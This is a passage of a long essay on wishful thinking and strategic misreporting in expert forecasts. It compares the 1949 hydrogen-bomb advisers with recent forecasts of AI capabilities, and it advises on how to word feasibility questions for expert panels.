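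One weakness of Mayraz's model is its prediction that doubling the stakes will double the shift. When he halved his students' stakes, the gap fell from £495 to £260, as the model predicts, but only 24 students faced the lower stakes and the difference could be chance. Engelmann and colleagues multiplied the loss by fifty and found almost no change. We therefore can't estimate the bias of a physicist who fears the destruction of cities by scaling up the bias of a student who might lose £5.

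The laboratory results give an idea of what shift is realistic. Suppose fear pushes every answer towards the harmless pattern by the same amount in log odds. The log odds of a correct answer were 1.27 for harmless patterns and 0.84 for feared ones, and half the difference is a shift of about 0.22. That would lower our physicist's estimate from 0.60 to 0.55. The second experiment had the largest bias, a shift of about 0.4 by the same calculation, which would lower her estimate from 0.60 to 0.50. These figures are rough because they are based on the average answers of many people over many trials, not one person's stated probability. But they suggest that a shift of −1 is large, more than twice the size of the biggest in these experiments.

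### Doctors, investors and others with a stake

Working experts make much larger errors, though it is harder to say how much of the error comes from desire. *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000) covers 343 Chicago doctors who estimated how long 468 patients would live when referring them to hospice care. Half the patients died within 24 days. Only 20 per cent of the forecasts were accurate, and most of the others were too long. The university's announcement of the results, *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (UChicago Medicine, 2000), put the average overestimate at 5.3 times actual survival.

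This looks like wishful thinking, since doctors generally want their patients to live. In support of that view, Christakis and Lamont found that forecasts were less accurate when the doctor had known the patient longer and seen them more recently, even though such a doctor has more information and ought to do better. The most experienced doctors were the most accurate, so experience seems to help.

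The overestimate also has other explanations. Jerome Groopman, a cancer specialist at Harvard who was not involved in the study, told the medical website KevinMD (2012) that these were a very select group of patients and that even the best oncologist cannot predict survival to within two or three weeks. Also, when a patient has five days left, a forecast can be at most five days too short but can easily be two months too long. A few such cases could push the average far above what is typical. The study shows that experts can be badly wrong in the direction they would prefer, but the 5.3 figure does not measure how much desire distorts a forecast.

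Mayraz groups Olsen's 1997 work on desirability bias among investment managers with studies that found biased beliefs but could not separate desire from other causes. Managers tend to buy the shares they expect to rise, so their hopes and forecasts will agree even if the forecasts came first. Similarly, a physicist may have doubted the Super before she opposed it.

Mayraz describes similar problems in two other well-known findings. People who have just bet on a horse become more confident that it will win, but a win would also show that they had chosen well. In mock lawsuits, people playing the plaintiff predicted higher awards than people playing the defendant, even when they were paid for accuracy. The researchers assigned the roles, so the roles must have caused the difference, but the players may have read the case mainly for arguments on their own side. Both problems apply to Teller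 and the classical Super, because it was his own design and he had spent years looking for ways to make it work.

In some markets, a stake in the outcome seems to do little harm. Eales, Engel and colleagues (1990), in *Grain Price Expectations of Illinois Farmers and Grain Merchandisers*, found that farmers and grain merchants mostly expected the same prices as those on the futures market, where people trade grain for later delivery. Their main error was overconfidence: they expected prices to vary less than the market implied. Having a public price probably helped, because anyone tempted to hope for more could look it up. In Huseynov and colleagues' study, cattle producers acting as buyers or sellers were too optimistic when they predicted bull prices from videos alone. The bias disappeared when they also received standard breeding data.

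Feedback does not always correct the bias. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected American football fans' predictions every week through the 2008 season. The fans could earn money for accuracy and saw their results each week, yet they remained too optimistic about their favourite teams. Massey and colleagues suggest that experience can teach people to tell strong teams from weak ones while also giving them more material to justify the forecast they prefer. A physicist who has worked on a weapon for ten years also has plenty of material to support whichever conclusion they favour.

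Forsythe and colleagues (1999) studied markets in which people bet on election results. Traders gave higher probabilities to the outcomes they preferred, both in these markets and in a laboratory version, yet relative prices in the laboratory stayed close to what theory predicted. This is encouraging for a group whose members want different things, but less so for a panel whose members all dread the same outcome.

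### Overstating a danger as a precaution

Fear can also push an estimate up. Some people sincerely expect the worst as a way of bracing themselves. Others state a higher figure than they believe because they think a missed danger would be worse than a false alarm. This is strategic misreporting, even if their motives are good.

The evidence for sincere pessimism is mixed. Krizan and Windschitl argued in their review that desire deserved more study because it might sometimes lower optimism. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that high stakes make both wanted and feared outcomes seem more likely, because people mistake their own agitation for a sign that the outcome will happen. De Molière and Harris (2016) failed to replicate this, and their combined analysis favoured no effect. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, most people leaned towards the comforting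 answer, but some leaned the other way. People who said they usually prepare for the worst tended to show less wishful thinking, although the link was weak.

A bad experience can make people pessimistic even when they aren't trying to be careful. Michaud and Sproul studied farmers' forecasts of their own crop yields and found that a recent severe loss was the strongest single predictor of pessimism. Something similar may have happened to Senator McMahon. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb years earlier than American intelligence agencies expected, and shortly afterward he warned that Stalin might soon have a Super.

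Deliberate overstatement is easier to analyse. Suppose an expert believes the probability is *q* and states *r*. She measures her error with the Brier score, but counts it three times over if the weapon works, because that is when a low figure would do the most damage. Her expected cost is

3*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*²,

which is lowest when *r* = 3*q*/(1 + 2*q*). If she believes 0.6, she will say 0.82. This triples the odds, so precaution adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log odds. It has the same form as Mayraz's shift, in the opposite direction.

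Dread and precaution can cancel out. If dread has lowered her sincere belief from 0.6 to 0.36, precaution brings the figure she states back up to 0.62. She looks almost perfectly calibrated, but she is wrong about the weapon and is not telling the committee what she believes. If she later speaks frankly to a friend, or joins a panel that rewards honest probabilities, the estimate she gives will drop by 26 percentage points without any new evidence.

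This means the GAC's better than even odds in 1949 could have come from members whose hopes lowered their private estimates and whose caution raised the number they reported. Nothing in the diaries and letters suggests that they privately thought the chances much lower, so the simpler explanation is still that dread did not distort their estimate. But because the two distortions can cancel out, a reasonable number from a frightened expert is weaker evidence of sound judgement than it appears.

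### How much bias to expect on a panel

Bias is likely to be largest when the evidence is ambiguous, when people fear the outcome, and when they cannot easily get better information. The evidence is strongest for ambiguity, which increased the bias in experiments by Mayraz and by Engelmann and colleagues. The evidence on fear comes from several experiments, but mainly from one team. Asking for a yes or no instead of a probability probably increases the bias. Paying people for accuracy seems to help only when it leads them to gather more information.

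A panel that was asked in 1949 whether anyone could build a hydrogen bomb met most of these conditions, and so does a panel asked today whether an AI system could soon help someone make a biological weapon. If all the members dread a yes, the laboratory results suggest that they might estimate a true probability of 0.60 as 0.50 to 0.55. If they have strong feelings and little evidence, it would be prudent to consider a shift as large as −1, which would lower the estimate to 0.36. The −1 shift is a stress test, since no experiment here has measured a bias that large in a stated probability.

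Laboratory experiments may understate the problem in some ways. Participants had seconds or minutes with evidence that someone else had chosen. Experts on a new technology spend months deciding which problems to study and when to stop looking for mistakes, so a small preference at each step could add up. Experts also influence the decision, which gives them a reason to misreport. Participants lacked that reason in most experiments, which deliberately gave them no influence over the outcome.

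Experts may do better in other respects. They can run calculations and tests, the equivalent of counting the dots, and colleagues can check their work. Ulam's calculations settled more about the classical Super than years of argument between people who wanted different answers.

Some people are more prone to wishful thinking than others. In three of Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, a person's bias in one half of the trials had a correlation of about 0.5 with their bias in the other half. But those trials repeated the same task on the same day, and nobody has shown that the tendency carries over from coloured dots to weapons physics. The comparison also requires repeated judgements, so it can't be made for an expert who makes only one judgement about one technology.

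## How expert forecasts of AI capabilities have compared with results

Experts on AI answer many questions at once and often learn within a year or two whether they were right, whereas experts on the Super had one event to predict and waited ten years for it. The organiser of a panel can therefore check how far AI experts tend to miss, and in which direction. They have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but several forecasts about what it would do outside tests have been too high.

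### Forecasts that were too low

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again supposing that large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, had reached various capabilities.

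One of these capabilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent a year and the risk with such an AI at 1.5 per cent. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median estimate was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if developers also stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

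Most participants thought no AI would match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8 per cent. The participants thought this capability would multiply the risk by five, but most expected it at least five years too late.

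Experts were not unusually bad at forecasting AI capabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and domain experts, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability each group assigned to what AI achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
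|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3 per cent has a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6 per cent has a score of 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four questions, although the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38.

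People who already expected rapid progress made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of 421 people. The AI Digest, a website, recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

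| Subject | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
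| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The same people gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI concluded from the reasons some of them gave in writing that they had underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise. But OpenAI sets the rating under its own safety policy, so the forecasters had to predict the company's judgement as well as what its models could do.

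The Forecasting Research Institute runs regular surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The eighth survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, asked about *time horizons*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The record at an 80 per cent success rate was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The record had risen in under three weeks by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected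 over eight months.

### Forecasts that were too high

The clearest overestimate also comes from biology. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Beforehand, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks. The results below are from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

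| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI that outscored virologists on written troubleshooting gave novices no measurable help in the lab. But the trial was small, with about five people succeeding in one group and four in the other, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Parry and colleagues also caution that the differences between groups of forecasters are noisy.

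An organiser who knew only about the virology test would probably tell a panel to raise its estimates, which would have made them worse in this trial. Some people who try to correct their own forecasts may have the same problem. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. The record was then about five hours. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that the January forecast already looked much too conservative and that a better guess was over 100 hours.

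In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. That figure is close to Cotra's January forecast and far below the correction, but nobody can cleanly score either forecast against it because METR had switched to new, harder tasks. METR also reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, February's 12 hours would have grown to about 70 rather than 27, so the new tasks probably give lower figures than the old ones.

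Leaders of AI companies have made some conspicuous overestimates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists as misses Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its tally of one success in five is weak evidence of how accurate developers usually are.

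*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and improving very quickly as a result. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same authors, estimates that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as predicted.

The gap is much larger for some measures of ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also found weaknesses in tasks that call for judgement. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An accurate forecast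 of test results can therefore still be wrong about the work that the test is supposed to represent.

### Outside checks on developers' claims

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in finding software weaknesses and building ways to exploit them, and called the model too dangerous for general release. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted an early reaction that the announcement "smells overhyped". Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cybersecurity tests.

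Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. On a scale combining about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated multi-step attacks.

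Epoch AI traced the sceptics' mistake to two causes. Some of the scores they used came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. Both models were also near the maximum score on several older tests, so those tests showed little of the difference between them.

Anthropic's other claim, about finding software flaws, was harder to confirm. After Mythos Preview came out, the number of serious flaws reported by twenty-one organisations rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The evidence therefore supported Anthropic's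 announcement well on exploits but left the claim about discovery uncertain. A panel that had to rate the whole announcement as either true or exaggerated would have missed this difference.

Outside checks on a developer's AI progress depend on what the developer lets reviewers see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of its reasoning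 on trust.

### Who might want which answer

Impressive capabilities attract customers and investors, so developers have a reason to exaggerate them as well as a reason to play down danger. By limiting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic presumably lost sales but also told the public that it had built something extraordinary. It is hard to say whether a wish to profit would have led the company to overstate or understate its claims.

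Correcting for someone else's supposed motives is also risky. Many of the AI Digest's forecasters reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because these would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks and invite scrutiny. This reasoning appears to be one reason their median forecast was 20 points too low.

Safety researchers' motives are just as hard to read. *AI 2027* warned about rapid progress and predicted more of it than occurred, which would fit a wish to be proved right or a precautionary overstatement, but the forecasters also published the shortfall themselves. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who had made an alarmed video about Mythos, was later accused of exaggerating. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50 per cent, a concession that someone determined to be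 vindicated would be unlikely to make.

Critics of the industry have reputations to protect too, and a dangerous new model would embarrass someone who has spent years calling AI overhyped. The virologists in the Active Site survey gave the highest forecasts of novices' success, including for the group that had no AI. Scientists may dislike the idea that a chatbot and a few weeks' practice can replace their training, but that should have led the virologists to predict that few novices would succeed. Perhaps their forecasts were high because people who do a task every day forget how hard it was to learn.

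Professional forecasters have a stake in the question of when AI will forecast better than they do. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to dispute a summary that had called the superforecasters "bullish" about AI beating them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes as a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, and so has the opposite interest. De Neufville had written in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but concluded in August 2026 that it was close. By then AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting competition, which is enough evidence to explain the change.

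### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

For another of the institute's studies, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI's dangers. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds.

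Neither the sceptics nor the concerned participants moved far towards the other group. Answering one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, and the concerned participants gave 40 per cent.

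Wishful thinking seems far too weak to explain this disagreement. The concerned group's 20 per cent and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent are 5.3 apart in log odds, while the largest shift in the laboratory experiments on fear was about 0.4. Even if wishful thinking had moved the two groups' estimates apart by 1 each, which would be a very large bias, a difference of 3.3 would remain. Dread should also have lowered the concerned group's estimates, bringing them closer to the sceptics'.

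Deliberate overstatement is harder to rule out from the numbers alone. Someone who privately believed the risk was 0.12 per cent would state 20 per cent if they gave a missed catastrophe about 200 times the weight of a false alarm, which is not an absurd weight when the catastrophe is human extinction. The simpler explanation is that both groups believed what they said. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted people by how much risk they forecast and did not measure which answer they wanted, so the study cannot test directly for wishful thinking.

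Forecasters' accuracy gives little hint of whether the more worried or the less worried side was fooling itself. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. In the Active Site survey, the most accurate forecasters gave a 0.18 per cent chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3 per cent for everyone surveyed, a small difference given how widely individuals varied.

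LEAP asked whether people expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. It also asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success.

| Group | Expect a positive effect | Median year for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 2028 |
| Experts | 57.5% | 2030 |
| Public | 42.0% | 2037 |

The more a group liked the prospect, the sooner it expected progress, which is consistent with wishful thinking. But the public also knows less about AI than the other groups, and people who see it improving quickly may like it better for that reason. The AI Digest's forecasters were an exception, as they were unusually afraid of AI but expected progress unusually soon. A better test would compare optimists and pessimists with similar knowledge, like the first check on the Super's advisers.

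### Old information, weak tests and slow updating

Some of these errors had causes other than wishful thinking. The AI Digest's survey told people that the three companies' annualized revenue was $4.7 billion, based partly on old numbers for OpenAI. Epoch AI put the true figure at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, while the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, so the old numbers explain at most about a fifth of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year, which few people had expected.

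Slow updating plausibly explains the LEAP forecast of time horizons. The forecast rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months implies doubling about every seven months. That was roughly the trend from 2019 to 2025, but the recent doubling time was closer to four months, which would have given more than six hours. The experts seem to have sensibly extrapolated the longer trend, although growth had already sped up. Their longer-term opinions have also shifted slowly. Between the summer of 2025 and spring 2026, their average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 rose by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

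In the 2025 study, the median expert estimated that epidemic risk would be five times higher if AI matched the top virologists. A few months after the institute announced that AI had done so, respondents to the Active Site survey still gave a baseline risk of 0.3 per cent. This does not prove that anyone failed to update, because the survey asked a slightly broader question and its respondents were partly different kinds of experts. The capability may also have seemed less frightening once it existed and no epidemic had followed. Either way, organisers should not assume that experts will revise their estimates as they said they would.

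Poor measurement makes it harder to judge forecasts against results. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but a plausible systematic error in the human times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. When a forecast differs from the measured horizon by a factor of two, the measurement itself may be off by that much.

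The size of a forecasting error is a rough guide to whether wishful thinking could explain it. Suppose dread had lowered forecasters' log odds by 1. Without it, the superforecasters would have given the olympiad gold medal a 6 per cent chance instead of 2.3 per cent, which is still a very bad forecast, so most of their error must have had another cause. The AI Digest forecasters would have given OpenAI's biological rating a 54 per cent chance instead of 30 per cent, so dread of that strength could have turned a good forecast into a poor one. Their written reasons do not suggest that this happened, though wishful thinkers might give similar reasons.

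The cause of the error in the virology forecast can't be identified this way. Biosecurity experts had good reason to hope that AI would not soon match the best virologists, and the date they predicted was too late. Wishful thinking could explain this, and so could knowing little about the newest models or expecting progress to stay as slow as it had been. Experts made the opposite error about novices in the laboratory, which is evidence against a general habit of playing down the danger, but those forecasts came from different people, after AI had already surprised the field. To separate the causes, someone would have had to record what each expert hoped for and knew about current models before asking for a date.

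## How to word a feasibility question

A small change in the wording of a question can move experts' forecasts by decades. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

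The dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years. The researchers' hopes cannot explain this, because the questions were assigned at random. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations group first had to think about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Grace and colleagues do not know whether either difference mattered.

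A gap like this also lets readers pick the answer they prefer. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that people cite the tasks date far more often than the occupations date. When he combined the answers to both questions, he got a 50 per cent chance by 2073.

### Name the result, then the routes

The main question should name the result and leave the method open, as in "Will any AI system be able to do this by 2030?" If the question is instead "Will larger language models be able to do this by 2030?", an expert who thinks language models have reached their limits can answer no while expecting some other kind of system to succeed. The General Advisory Committee (GAC) focused on the result in 1949, when it gave odds for the whole effort but declined to rate any single design.

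The organiser should then ask about each known route separately. An expert who doubts a particular method can then say so without lowering the estimate for the result. Separate estimates also help if a route later fails. A separate figure for the classical Super would have shown whether Oppenheimer's panel overreacted to its failure.

### Fix the date, the effort and who is trying

For 39 shorter-term tasks, Grace and colleagues defined "feasible" to mean that a leading laboratory with ample resources could get AI to do the task within a year, if it wanted to. This definition specifies who would attempt the task and how long they would have, and it assumes the laboratory is willing.

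A question about a dangerous capability needs two changes to that definition. First, the people who would misuse the capability may be a small group with a model that somebody else built, so the question has to specify which model they have, how much money they have, and whether the model's safeguards are still in place. Second, a developer may produce the capability unintentionally by training a generally better model, so the question should count a capability whether or not anyone was aiming for it.

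Forecasts also depend on whether a question fixes the year or the probability. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed years and asked for the probability by each one, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for the years. For the tasks question, the first group's combined forecast reached 50 per cent in 34 years and the second group's in 17. The raw answers that Adamczewski published show the same pattern. The median respondent asked when the chance would reach 50 per cent said 20 years, while the median respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said 30 per cent.

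Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The organiser of a small panel can do better by asking each expert both ways. If an expert says there is a 50 per cent chance by 2032 and later says 25 per cent for the same year, the organiser can show her both answers and ask which one she believes.

### Say what would settle it, and who decides

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. People will probably still disagree in 2030 about which description fits best, so the institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each one at that time. The average expert answered 23 per cent for rapid progress, and the institute at first misreported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

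*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that nobody can work out a probability from a question that does not ask for one. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 25 per cent chance. She expects 85 per cent of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20 per cent to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The share she should predict is

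0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.36.

She would answer 36 per cent while believing 25. Some of her colleagues probably misread the question and gave their own probability, so the average mixes personal probabilities with forecasts of the panel's vote. The institute corrected its report, but it had a good reason for the odd wording, because nobody could score the forecasts without the panel's vote. It could have asked each expert for both her own probability and a forecast of the vote, then reported the first and scored the second.

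The choice of judge also changes the question, as it did when the AI Digest's forecasters had to predict OpenAI's rating of its own models. An outside judge is better if the developer will give the judge access. The question should also say what happens if nobody runs the test. Otherwise a missing result will look like a "no", and a developer could get that "no" by declining to test.

### Separate can, will and should

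Both of the survey's long-range questions told people to think about feasibility, "not adoption", but some may not have done so. In the preprint of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that respondents might have taken the occupations question to require that employers actually replace their workers. A later review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), described that question as requiring economic deployment, which its wording rules out. Respondents hurrying through the survey could easily make the same mistake as specialists writing about it.

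One sentence of instruction is evidently not enough, so it is safer to ask about feasibility and use in separate questions. Suppose an expert thinks a serious attempt would have a 49 per cent chance of success, and that there is a 50 per cent chance anyone will make one. If success requires a serious attempt, the overall chance of success is about 25 per cent. Either figure would be an honest report of the expert's view, so an adviser could give a committee the higher one to alarm it or the lower one to calm it, unless the committee has asked for both.

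The third question is whether anyone should do it. An expert who thinks a capability would be a disaster can say so there, and has less reason to express that view by giving a low probability. The GAC's main report similarly put the odds in one part and the members' hopes in another, though six members combined the two in their annex. A separate question may well reduce strategic misreporting. It probably does less to reduce wishful thinking, which affects what the expert believes before she sees the form. But it records what she wanted, which the organiser can later use to look for bias.

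The question of whether something can be built should come before the question of whether it should be. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) models how earlier answers influence later ones when experts fill in a form by themselves. The paper deals with numerical answers, but writing a paragraph on why nobody should build something may also impair an expert's judgment of whether somebody could.

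### Ask about routes nobody has listed

Take some dangerous capability and call it X. Experts know of one route to it and give that route a 15 per cent chance of working by the end of 2030. They give a 40 per cent chance that some route nobody has listed will work by then. If the two are independent, both fail with probability 0.85 × 0.60, and the chance of reaching X is

1 − (0.85 × 0.60) = 0.49.

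An official who asked only about the known route would hear 15 per cent and might reasonably decide that preparing for X could wait. If he had asked about the result instead, the same experts would have told him the probability was close to 50 per cent. If the known route then failed, he would think the danger had passed, although the probability of X was still 40 per cent.

The routes may share a cause of failure. Perhaps X depends on practical knowledge that nobody has written down and no AI system can learn. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of an obstacle like this, which would block every route, and that the experts allowed for it in their 15 and 40 per cent. All the successes then have to come from the 60 per cent of cases without the obstacle. In those cases the known route works with probability 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 and an unlisted one with probability 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. If the routes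 are otherwise independent, the chance of reaching X is

0.60 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.33) = 0.45.

The total falls only from 49 to 45 per cent. But if the known route fails, the chance of X now drops to 35 per cent instead of 40, because the failure is some evidence that the obstacle exists.

The total must lie between 40 per cent, if the known route works only when an unlisted one does, and 55 per cent, if the known route and an unlisted one never both work. With one known route, leaving out the unlisted ones is therefore a far bigger mistake than misjudging how the routes are related. The relationship matters much more when there are many known routes. Five routes at 15 per cent each give a total of 56 per cent if they are independent, but 15 per cent if they all succeed or fail together.

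The 40 per cent is the weakest number in the example. At 20 per cent the total would be 32 per cent, and at 60 per cent it would be 66 per cent. An expert can't inspect a route that nobody has thought of, but she can consider how many capable groups are looking for one and how often the field has reached a goal by a method nobody had listed a few years earlier. Her figure will still be uncertain, so a committee should see how the total changes with it.

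### What happens when a question splits the possibilities

People tend to overlook whatever a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches, and found that people were quite insensitive to missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people moved only part of a removed branch's probability to "all other", mainly because the missing causes did not come to mind.

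Even in their own field, experts give a possibility more probability when more of the cases it covers are named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 doctors at Stanford a case of abdominal pain and asked for the probabilities of different diagnoses, which the doctors knew had to add up to 100 per cent. Half of them saw two named illnesses and "none of the above", and on average gave "none of the above" 50 per cent. The others saw the same list with three more illnesses named. On average, they gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, and gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, 16 per cent instead of 31.

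This suggests that experts will put the chance of an unlisted route too low. An organiser could try to correct for this by asking separately about kinds of unlisted route, such as a new training method or a new combination of existing tools, but splitting the category can inflate the total. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007) gave 86 Dutch general practitioners three cases, including the same abdominal pain case, and did not require their answers to add up to 100.

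| Case | "Other" as one option | The same possibilities split into four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 123% |
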